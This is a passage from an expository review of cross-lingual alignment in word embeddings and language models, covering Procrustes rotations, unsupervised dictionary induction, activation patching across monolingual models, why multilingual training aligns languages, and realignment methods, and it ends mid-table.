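Mikolov and colleagues let W stretch the space as well as rotate it. Later researchers got better translations by requiring W to be orthogonal, so that it could rotate and reflect the space but preserved all lengths and angles. Finding the best orthogonal W is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.

Let the columns of X be the source vectors and the columns of Y their translations, in the same order. An orthogonal W doesn't change the size of X, so

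‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WXYᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes this trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (If the vectors are centred, YXᵀ is their cross-covariance, up to a constant factor.) Substituting this gives

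tr(WXYᵀ) = tr(WVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀWVΣ)

The product UᵀWV is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the numbers in Σ. It reaches that sum when UᵀWV is the identity matrix, which means

W = UVᵀ

For example, suppose "one" is at (2, 0) and "two" at (0, 1), while *uno* is at (0, 3) and *dos* at (−1, 0). If we skip the centring to keep the numbers simple, YXᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (6, 0). Its decomposition has 6 and 1 on the diagonal of Σ, and UVᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. This W sends "two" exactly to *dos*. It sends "one" to (0, 2), which is in the same direction as *uno* but closer to the origin.

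An unrestricted map would match both pairs exactly by stretching one axis by half. But when there are no more pairs than dimensions, an unrestricted map can nearly always match them exactly, even if the words are not translations of each other. A rotation can't do this because it leaves the distances between words unchanged.

### Finding the map without a dictionary

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) found a rotation in three steps, using only separate texts in each language.

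1. A classifier learns to distinguish rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, while W changes to make the classifier fail. If it can no longer tell them apart, the two clouds of vectors roughly overlap.
2. Among frequent words, the method collects pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours. It treats them as a dictionary and computes W = UVᵀ from them.
3. Some vectors, called hubs, are close to very many others and would appear as the translation of too many words. The method therefore replaces the cosine similarity of two words with 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y), where r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

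The table shows how often the first choice was correct for 1,500 English words, with 200,000 candidates in the other language. The comparison system used a 5,000-word dictionary and the same correction for hubs.

| From English to | With a dictionary | Without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
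| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

The vectors came from Wikipedia, and it helped a lot that its editions cover many of the same topics. When the mapping was learned from a dictionary, English-to-Italian word translation accuracy was 63.7% with Wikipedia vectors and 44.9% with vectors from general web text. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the training text.

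The first step is also unreliable. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) ran it ten times per language pair on vectors from web and news text in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*. With default settings, it succeeded in three of the ten runs for Italian and none for Finnish.

Their own method starts from each word's similarities to all the other words in its language. If two spaces had the same shape, "two" and the Italian *due* would have the same list of similarities in a different order. The method therefore sorts each list and matches the words whose sorted lists are most alike. The resulting dictionary was only 0.52% correct for English and Italian. The method then alternates between fitting a rotation to the current dictionary and building a new dictionary from nearest neighbours. At first it ignores a random 90% of the possible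 matches, which keeps it from settling on a bad solution. All ten runs succeeded for every language, with average accuracies of 48.1% for Italian, 48.2% for German, 37.3% for Spanish and 32.6% for Finnish. The method failed completely when it started from a random dictionary instead.

### Do the spaces have the same shape?

Both methods rely on the isomorphism assumption, which is that the word vectors of two languages form approximately the same shape. In the ideal case, the distance between any two words would equal the distance between their translations.

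Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested this by linking each word to its nearest neighbour. For ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, the links formed the same network only once. This is a very strict test, since a tiny shift can change which neighbour is nearest. Their other tests used the method of Conneau and colleagues:

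- **Languages:** Accuracy from English was 82% for Spanish and 33% for Turkish, but below 0.1% for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Finnish stayed at zero with a corpus of 1.7 billion words.
- **Domains:** English to Spanish worked when both sets of vectors came from Wikipedia, from parliamentary debates or from medical texts. Accuracy was near zero when the two came from different domains.
- **Algorithms:** English to Spanish also fell to zero when the two languages' vectors came from different learning algorithms.

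Much of this was a failure to find a usable map that did exist. When Søgaard and colleagues started from words spelled the same in both languages, accuracy rose to 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) reports the same problem when both spaces are English. Precision was almost 100% when the same algorithm produced both spaces and 0% when different algorithms did, although a linear map existed in the second case too.

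Finnish remained far below the 83% that Spanish reached with the same kind of starting dictionary, and a search failure can't explain the gap. Languages with different structures may produce differently shaped spaces, but Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) argue in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* that too little training text is usually more important. They mapped English onto itself, using a second set of vectors trained on less text, so differences between languages couldn't affect the result. A perfect score required a million sentences for frequent words and five million for rare ones, which is more than most low-resource Wikipedias contain.

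They also shrank the Spanish Wikipedia to match smaller ones. Their score is the average of one divided by the correct translation's rank, so 1 means the correct translation always came first. Cutting the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of the Quechua one lowered the Spanish score from 0.572 to 0.037, below Quechua's 0.054. Having so little text is enough to ruin the map for any language. But with both scores this close to zero, the comparison couldn't have detected an effect of language structure.

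Basque is more informative because its scores were well above zero:

| Condition | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Same amount of text | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same topics as well | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Word endings removed as well | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Only 0.048 of the gap's fall from 0.291 to 0.129 came from equalising the amount of text and the topics. The rest came from replacing each word with its dictionary form, which removes a structural difference between the languages and narrowed the gap mainly by making the Spanish results worse. Vulić and colleagues present the whole fall as support for their view, but the Basque results fit the structural explanation better than the training-data one.

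The mismatch also depends on how the vectors are trained. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2019), Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues learned vectors for both languages together from translated text, and the spaces were more alike than those of vectors learned separately and mapped afterwards. *IsoVec* (2022) made separately trained spaces more alike by adding measures of their similarity to the training objective. These results don't rule out an effect of language structure.

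### Language models that never shared any training

Static vectors contain no sentence structure, so language models are a harder test. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) applied the Procrustes rotation to separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. A parser trained on the English model's states worked reasonably well on rotated states from the other models, especially from the middle layers. For most pairs, it did worse than a parser built on a jointly trained bilingual model.

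Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) extended this to decoders in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They compared nine of the Goldfish models, each trained on text in a single language: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish. Each model had 125 million parameters, its own vocabulary and about 1,000 megabytes of training text. English text in the other corpora could have helped align the models, so the researchers checked 5,000 lines from each. At most 0.1% were English, or about one megabyte per corpus.

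They first compared the last layers with CKA, which scores how similar in shape two sets of states are. Across all 36 language pairs, translations from FLORES averaged 0.78, while randomly paired sentences averaged 0.17. These scores use an average over each sentence that gives later words more weight. For a plain average, the main results give 0.72 for translations and 0.15 for random pairs, but the individual scores in the appendix average about 0.79 and 0.23, with no translation score below 0.73. The gap between translations and random pairs is nearly the same in both versions, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

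CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on the two larger amounts also had about three times as many parameters, which may explain part of the rise. Five larger models from different research groups, in Chinese, English, Italian, Polish and Portuguese, showed the same pattern, with an average CKA of 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for random pairs.

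Here too, models of languages with similar syntax tended to have more similar representations. The rank correlation between CKA and syntactic distance was −0.64, stronger than for ancestry (−0.37) or geography (−0.44). These distances are correlated with one another, though, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to separate their effects. All nine models were trained on comparable amounts of text, so a shortage of data in some languages can't easily explain the pattern, though it could for the Wikipedia vectors.

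### A single rotation between two models

A high CKA doesn't provide a map between two spaces, so Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences per language pair. They then used the mapped states to find the translations of about 1,000 new sentences. The table gives averages for the last layer.

| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
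| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Linear map with an offset | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The freer maps placed sentences closer to their targets on average but found fewer translations. Overfitting can't fully explain this, because their errors were also lower on new sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the freer maps distort the angles between sentences. A rotation preserves these angles, and the search for the nearest sentence depends on them.

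The rotation is far from exact. In layer 8, where it found more translations than in the last layer, the remaining error was 79 to 93% as large as the target states for the four language pairs examined. Most of this error lay in directions where the target states vary little, so it can leave the ranking of sentences nearly intact.

### Can one model use another's state?

Activation patching is a more demanding test because the receiving model has to compute something from another model's state. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model "The capital of France is" and took its states at "France". They rotated these states, reusing the rotations fitted on translated sentences, and inserted them at the country's name in a German prompt about another country, such as Italy. They replaced the states at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Thirty countries gave 870 combinations for each target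 language.

A trial counted as a success if the German name for Paris became more probable than without the patch. Patching in the rotated states succeeded in 85% of trials in German and in 66 to 85% across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Using states from the receiving model's own run on the donor country succeeded in 76 to 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states succeeded in about 50%, and unrotated English states in clearly fewer.

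The researchers chose the starting layer separately for each language, partly to maximise the rotation's score. With the layer fixed in advance, the German figure was 79.7%, compared with 97.6% for the model's own states and 48.5% for random vectors. The rotated states also beat random vectors on six other kinds of fact, such as the country a city is in (74.7% against 43.3%), though three of these comparisons were too small to be conclusive.

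Zhou and colleagues describe these successes as flipping the model's prediction, but their measure is much weaker, because Paris can become more probable while Rome remains the model's answer. Overwriting Italy's state also removes information that leads the model to answer "Rome", and some of the probability that Rome loses may go to other capitals, whichever country the new state came from. Random vectors don't resemble any country's state, so they only partly control for this. Rotated states from a third country would be a better control.

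*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting a success only if the receiving model generated the donor's answer. The study tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, replacing a single state in the receiving model with a rotated and rescaled state from the donor. The median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the receiving model itself and at most 2.2% for controls such as random rotations. So a rotation can carry a specific fact from one model to another. But the study did not test this across languages, and large models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text. Nobody seems to have run this stricter test on models that share neither a language nor any training text.

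### Alignable is weaker than aligned

The Goldfish results are good evidence that joint training isn't necessary for two languages' states to have similar shapes. Fitting the rotation can't have created the similarity, because a rotation preserves every distance within the English space, and the researchers tested it on new sentences. But finding the right rotation took thousands of translated sentences, which many low-resource languages lack. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings (vectors for whole texts) between different models without paired examples. Zhou and colleagues did not try such a method on their monolingual models.

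Two spaces are alignable if some map carries one onto the other, and aligned if they need no map. Without a map, only 0.2% of sentences in the Goldfish models matched their translations, whereas Libovický and colleagues matched most sentences in mBERT without one. A probe for plural nouns fitted on the English Goldfish model would be useless on the German one until the German states were rotated, but in a jointly trained model such a probe often works on another language without changes.

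## Why do languages align in training without translated text?

Two languages in one model usually line up without the rotation that separately trained models need, although training only rewards the model for predicting tokens. Researchers have proposed five causes:

- **Shared subwords:** Tokens such as "DNA" or "Paris" occur in many languages with the same meaning. They could act as anchors that pull the words around them together.
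- **Shared parameters:** The same layers process every language, so whatever they learn from English text is also available for Spanish.
- **Limited capacity:** A model has limited room, and using one representation for two languages saves some of it.
- **Similar structure:** Languages describe the same world, so a word and its translation have similar relations to other words.
- **Hidden translations:** Web text contains some translated passages by accident.

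All five are present in an ordinary multilingual model, so the best evidence comes from models that researchers trained with one of them removed.

### Removing shared subwords

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, trained small bilingual versions of mBERT on English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They then replaced the English with "Fake-English", made by shifting the code of every character so that it shared no tokens with the other language. The table shows how well each model did in the other language after training on labelled English or Fake-English. Guessing would give 33% in natural language inference.

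| Tested on | Inference, from English | Inference, from Fake-English | Named entities, from English | Named entities, from Fake-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 57.1 | 54.2 |

Shared tokens therefore added at most three points. The experiment is also evidence that alignment doesn't require hidden translations. If an English Wikipedia page quotes a Spanish sentence, the experiment shifts the quotation's characters too, so the quotation never appears in ordinary Spanish tokens beside the Fake-English.

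*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* describes a similar test with English and French, Russian or Chinese. Removing all shared tokens, or anchors, lowered inference and parsing scores by about one point on average and raised named entity scores by about one point. Adding anchors helped by a larger margin, especially between distant languages. When the researchers replaced some training words with dictionary translations, inference accuracy in Chinese rose from 68.9% to 72.1%.

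Models with separate vocabularies can still have other anchors. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) points to the special tokens that mark sentence boundaries, the vectors that encode a word's position, and a step in BERT's training that replaces some words with random ones, possibly from the other language. One condition in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure* removed several of these at once. Each language had its own token and position vectors and its own output layer, and random replacements came from the same language. Inference accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average but was still 72.7% in French. These anchors help, but the model can align languages without them, unlike some of the models in *When is BERT Multilingual?*

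### Separating the layers

Giving each language its own layers hurt performance far more. The models in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure* had eight layers, and the table shows how many points the average score changed when the two languages did not share some of them.

| Separate for each language | Inference | Named entities | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position vectors | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
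| Layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Token and position vectors, layers 1–3 | −7.8 | −10.0 | −4.3 |
| Layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
| Token and position vectors, layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

The paper describes the last result as random performance. That is true of inference in Russian (35.8%) and Chinese (34.4%), but French still reached 51.6% with only two shared layers. Some of the loss may also come from the method, because fine-tuning on English changed only the shared layers, which left little to adapt in models with six separate layers. The results include no English scores to show how much this mattered.

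Two languages can share a model's layers even if the model isn't trained on both at once. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) trained a BERT on English alone, then froze its layers and trained new token vectors on text in a second language. They then fine-tuned the layers on an English task, swapped in the new token vectors and tested the model in the second language.

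Average inference accuracy across 15 languages, including English, was 67.8%. It rose to 70.0% when each language also had its own position vectors and the researchers added noise during fine-tuning. Bilingual models trained jointly, with separate vocabularies, averaged 71.1%. Layers trained only on English were nearly as useful for other languages as layers trained on both. The English layers must compute something that also helps predict Greek or Thai words, which is good evidence that similar structure between languages matters for alignment.

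The same method works poorly on a model that is already multilingual. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) froze XLM-R and learned new token vectors from a random start, and the result was much worse than the unmodified model. The paper suggests that XLM-R keeps languages, or at least scripts, in different regions, and that the new vectors did not end up in the right one.

### Does a lack of room force languages together?

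*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure* proposes that languages have similarly shaped representations and that a model saves capacity by aligning them. If limited capacity were the main cause, smaller models should transfer better. K and colleagues varied the size of a 12-layer model and measured how far its natural language inference accuracy dropped from Fake-English to Russian. The drop was largest in the smallest model, at 18.9 points with 4 million parameters, compared with 13.3 with 133 million and 14.2 with 283 million.

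The smallest model had the largest gap, but it also did poorly on the task in Fake-English, so it may have been too weak to learn either language properly. The gap widened slightly at the largest model sizes, as the capacity explanation predicts, but too little to mean much. Depth had a clearer effect. Going from one layer to 24, with roughly the same number of parameters, narrowed the gap from 21.6 points to 11.3. The number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different words, made no consistent difference.

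### Translations hidden in the training text

Web text includes some accidental translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Only 0.34% of the documents or document fragments contained a translated sentence pair, but together they held more than 30 million pairs linking English with 44 other languages.

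They then trained smaller models with and without this text and tested them on translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. Removing the translations lowered the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1, but the score of a model with 8 billion parameters fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model evidently learned to translate mostly from other training data, although automatic filters would have missed some translations.

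Shao and colleagues measured both translation ability and alignment, which are not the same. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish, and removed all documents that their filter identified as bilingual.

| Training text | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 |
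| Only other mixed-language text put back | 12.4 |

Part of the collapse was a failure to switch languages. Asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Its German was also worse, scoring 7.7 against 17.4. It tended to keep the gist of a sentence and lose details, for example by translating "kids" as *Familie* ("family").

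Scores on reasoning and inference tests hardly changed when bilingual documents were left out of training. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that cross-lingual understanding doesn't need bilingual text, but most of these tests seem to pose each question in a single language, so a model could pass them without sharing representations between languages. The hidden states are better evidence. In layer 12 of 24, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 93.7% of the time with bilingual documents and 92.5% without them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1% in layer 12 and from 40.7% to 19.7% in layer 6.

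Hidden translations therefore make word-level alignment more precise, but sentences align almost as well without them. The filter skipped any document with less than roughly 2% of its text in the second language, so an occasional translated phrase would have remained. The Fake-English experiment does not have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

### When is similar structure enough?

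If nothing in the text links *perro* to "dog", a model can only match them by how they relate to other words. K and colleagues tried to weaken these relations by randomly swapping words within each sentence during pretraining. At the highest level of swapping, accuracy on natural language inference fell from 70.9 to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1% in Hindi. Named entity recognition scores fell much further, from 62.9 to 2.9 in Hindi. The researchers conclude that similar word order is important. But shuffling also makes each language harder to learn, and the fine-tuning text had normal word order, which the models had rarely seen. Testing the same models in English would have helped to separate these effects.

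Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, used arithmetic to avoid the complications of natural language. They trained a one-layer model on two "languages" with different tokens for the numbers 0 to 112. In the simplest condition, the model learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112.

A learner can't tell which tokens correspond from addition alone. In a smaller example with the numbers 0 to 6, where counting wraps around to 0 after 6, 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplying every number by 3 gives 6 + 2 = 1, which is also correct. The same holds for every other sum, so a learner could match 2 in one language with 6 in the other without contradiction.

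In general, let σ relabel the numbers being added and τ relabel the answers. The relabelling preserves an operation f if, for all a and b,

τ(f(a, b)) = f(σ(a), σ(b))

For addition, this allows σ(x) = kx + d and τ(x) = kx + 2d, where k is any nonzero number and d is any number. With 113 numbers, that gives 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabellings, and no answer keeps its label in all of them. Subtraction cancels d, which leaves τ(x) = kx, so zero always keeps its label but the other answers can change. Taking the larger of two numbers depends on their order, and the only relabelling that preserves the order of all 113 numbers leaves every number unchanged.

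Riemenschneider and Frank predicted that a number would align across languages only if the tasks fixed its identity in this way. They trained 20 models for each combination of tasks and compared the average hidden states for the same answer in the two languages. They also fine-tuned each model in one language to detect a particular answer, either 0 or 1, and tested it in the other language.

| Tasks learned | Answers fixed | Cosine similarity, answer 0 | Cosine similarity, other answers | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
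|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition, taught as two tasks | None | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and maximum | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

The results match the prediction closely. Another test changed the network instead of the tasks. The models above use separate vectors for a number as an input and as an answer, but this test used the same vector for both within each language. This forces σ and τ to be the same, so d must be 0, which fixes zero even when addition is the only task. The researchers then read each answer through the other language's output tokens. This gave the right token 86% of the time for sums equal to zero, but only 1% of the time for other sums.

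The models trained on addition alone still stored both languages' answers in nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace, and deleting one language's subspace lowered accuracy in the other by 99 points. Thus, even a subspace that both languages depend on can encode different things along the same direction in each language.

The argument is a better explanation of which words can align than of why they do. A model could store each number in a different direction for each language and still answer every question correctly. Even with addition and maximum, reading answers through the other language's tokens worked only 12.5% of the time. Natural languages contain far more relations than arithmetic does, but a rare word appears in few of them. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore expect rare words and low-resource languages to align less reliably.

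### When do languages stay apart?

Keeping languages separate can be useful when the language of a text predicts its content. For example, Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess a city before it has learned any facts.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied this by training models of about 2 million parameters on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates. The templates shared no words across languages, but the names, cities and years were the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages during training and others in only one. The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100%.

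The researchers tested two properties of the data:

- **How informative the language is:** They added new facts so that each city and year became equally common in both languages. In a second version, they added the same facts in whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. Transfer was worse in the second version, although no more or fewer facts appeared in both languages.
- **How easy the language is to recognise:** They switched to a tokenizer that splits text into single characters, so that a model had to read several tokens to identify the language. Transfer improved. When they wrote one language in capitals, which made it recognisable again, transfer got worse.

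Blum and colleagues explain both results by the order of learning. If language is a useful clue and easy to detect, a model learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts, and it then represents the facts separately for each language. The result with capital letters has another possible explanation, because that experiment also removed the letters the two languages had shared. Names and cities remained shared tokens, so we can't tell from the study what happens when languages share no tokens.

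They also measured how similar a fact's representations were across languages, relative to their similarity within one language. This score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. But the score and the accuracy each depend on how many facts appear in both languages, so the correlation does not establish that early unification causes facts to transfer.

Their account may seem to conflict with the Fake-English result, since disguising every character makes a language trivial to recognise but hardly affected transfer. The two may be compatible because a text's language helps predict which city it will mention, but not whether one sentence follows from another. Making a language easy to recognise would then harm transfer more for facts than for inference.

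### Does a second language change the first?

As languages align, English may shift too, rather than staying fixed while the others move towards it. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red.

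Bilingual models differed more from English-only models than English-only models with different random starts differed from each other. This was true on average for all eight languages, whether the researchers matched the amount of English or the total amount of training, though some margins of error were wide. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where languages usually look most alike.

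Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the difference remains after they rotate one model's space onto the other's. That adds no evidence, because they rotate the concepts and the contrasts together, which leaves every position along a contrast unchanged. More seriously, they did not train any model on English plus something other than a language, such as computer code, and any extra material might shift English concepts. The changes were also small when measured by each concept's nearest neighbours, which differed only slightly more than between two English-only models.

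### How early does sharing appear?

Körner and colleagues looked for shared concepts at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B. At each point they repeated the patching test that made the model write *moulin* instead of the French for "skirt", averaging over up to 42 language pairs. EuroLLM's training text included translations from the start, so the study shows when concepts become shared but not whether they would become shared without translations.

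For most language pairs, patching produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even at early checkpoints. When the output was English, states from a task of copying English words worked best at first. For Chinese and Russian output, the multilingual average was as good or better throughout. There was thus no clear early stage in which each language had only its own concepts. But EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, and its checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average, which is more than Shao and colleagues used to train a whole model. A language-specific stage could have ended before the first checkpoint.

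The output language mattered more than the input language, presumably because the patch replaces most of what the model has computed from the input word. Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian, which is also their order by share of the training text. Results with Swahili, which was not in the training data, fluctuated much more.

Some of the apparent improvement came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model wrote "avocado", and with patching it wrote "attorney", the reference answer. Averaging over many languages had removed an ambiguity that exists in French but not in most of the others. The Spanish *mañana* also changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying a word that looks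 English, so it translated the French *tour* as "tower". The model could already have encoded these translations.

Ordinary translation improved again in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. In this phase, EuroLLM's developers replaced translations that mostly involved English with translations among many languages. Körner and colleagues suggest that this helped align the smaller languages. But the share of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and books, also rose from 9% to 34%, which could have had the same effect.

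## Does forcing languages into alignment improve transfer?

Forcing languages into alignment, or realignment, sometimes improves transfer, but usually only by a point or two, and it makes transfer to some languages worse. It uses extra training or a fitted map to pull translations together in a model's representation space. Researchers have good reason to try it, because a model usually transfers best to the languages it aligns most closely with English.

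### Three ways to pull languages together

The simplest method rotates one language's hidden states toward another's and leaves the model unchanged. A program called a word aligner estimates which words correspond in a pair of translated sentences, such as "apple" and *Apfel* in "I ate the apple" and *Ich habe den Apfel gegessen*. The researcher collects the hidden states of many such word pairs and fits a Procrustes rotation to them. *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) mentions studies that did this with 10,000 to 30,000 sentence pairs.

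A rotation can't change the distances between words within a language. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, retrained mBERT itself instead. Let f(i, s) be the model's state for word i of a sentence s, and f(j, t) its state for the matching word j of the English translation t. Training reduces the squared distance between the two, added up over all word pairs:

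L = Σ ‖f(i, s) − f(j, t)‖²

The model could bring L down to zero by giving every word the same state. Cao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving any English word away from its state in the original model, f₀:

R = Σ ‖f(j, t) − f₀(j, t)‖²

Training minimised L + λR with λ = 1, which moves the other languages towards English while English stays roughly in place. The training data included up to 250,000 sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament.

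Contrastive training compares each translation with wrong candidates. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply it to whole sentences, so they don't need a word aligner. They average a sentence's states at one layer into a vector h. For a sentence s and its translation t, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(h_s, h_t)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h_s, h_v)/τ) ]

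where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all candidates v in the batch, including t. A small τ makes the loss more sensitive to close competitors. With τ = 0.1 and one wrong candidate, similarities of 0.9 for the translation and 0.7 for the other sentence give a loss of 0.13, while equal similarities give 0.69. The model therefore gains nothing by making all its states identical. A few hundred sentence pairs per lower-resource language were enough for this method.

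### Early gains and a stricter test

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on natural language inference in English and tested it in Bulgarian, French, German, Greek and Spanish. Realignment raised average accuracy across the five languages from 70.8% to 73.6%, while a rotation fitted on word pairs raised it only to 70.9%. Accuracy in Bulgarian and Greek rose by more than four points each, matching models trained on machine-translated examples in those languages. With only 10,000 sentence pairs per language, the average gain was about one point.

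Alignment itself improved much more. After realignment, the share of words whose nearest state in the other language belonged to the right word in the right sentence rose from 24.1% to 50.3%. Cao and colleagues concluded that alignment is "causally predictive" of transfer.

Wu and Dredze then tested such methods on four tasks, in English and eight other languages, with five random seeds. They used up to a million sentence pairs per language. The table shows average scores with pairs from OPUS-100, a collection of mixed quality.

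| Model | Inference | Named entities | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, squared distance | 70.3 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 52.8 |
| mBERT, contrastive | 70.4 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 53.3 |
| XLM-R base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R base, squared distance | 75.8 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 55.9 |
| XLM-R base, contrastive | 76.1 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

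The contrastive loss helped mBERT slightly in tagging and parsing, but neither method clearly helped XLM-R. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.4 to 1.4 points. Switching to the larger XLM-R gained 1.4 to 4.6 points without any realignment.

Wu and Dredze also tried rotations, which lowered XLM-R's named entity score from 66.4 to 54.2. But for this test they froze the model and trained extra layers on top, whereas in their other tests they fine-tuned the whole model, so freezing may explain much of the drop.

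Luck could explain the gains of about one point that Cao and colleagues saw in French and Spanish, since Wu and Dredze say that earlier results came from a single random seed. Luck is less likely to explain the gains in Bulgarian and Greek, which Wu and Dredze did not test. But the choice of languages can't fully explain why the two teams' results differ, because Cao and colleagues report similar gains in Arabic and Chinese, which both teams tested. Wu and Dredze also used a different penalty, which kept the model's weights, rather than its English states, close to their original values. Cleaner translations made little difference to their results.

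### When does realignment help?

Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, suggest another possible reason for the negative result. Wu and Dredze found their word pairs with FastAlign, a word aligner that makes many mistakes. When Gaschi and colleagues used FastAlign pairs with XLM-R base, average tagging accuracy fell from 78.8% to 78.6%, but it rose to 79.9% when they used pairs from a bilingual dictionary. The named-entity score rose from 60.4 to 61.4 with FastAlign and to 63.9 with the dictionary.

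The gains also depended on the model and the language. Tagging accuracy for DistilmBERT, a compressed version of mBERT with six layers, rose from 73.1% to 78.0%. In Arabic it rose from 51.0% to 65.5%, slightly above that of XLM-R large, which has five times as many parameters. In French it rose by only half a point. Gaschi and colleagues suggest that realignment helps most where alignment is poor. Fine-tuning small models on English tagging also destroys much of their existing alignment, which leaves more for realignment to restore.

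In *AlignFreeze*, Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 34 languages each for tagging and named entities, 12 for inference and 11 for question answering, giving 91 combinations of task and language for each model. They counted a combination as helped or harmed if the average over five runs changed by more than one standard deviation. They also repeated the test with the lower half of the layers frozen during realignment.

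| Model | Helped | Harmed | Helped, lower half frozen | Harmed, lower half frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilmBERT | 62 | 8 | 65 | 6 |
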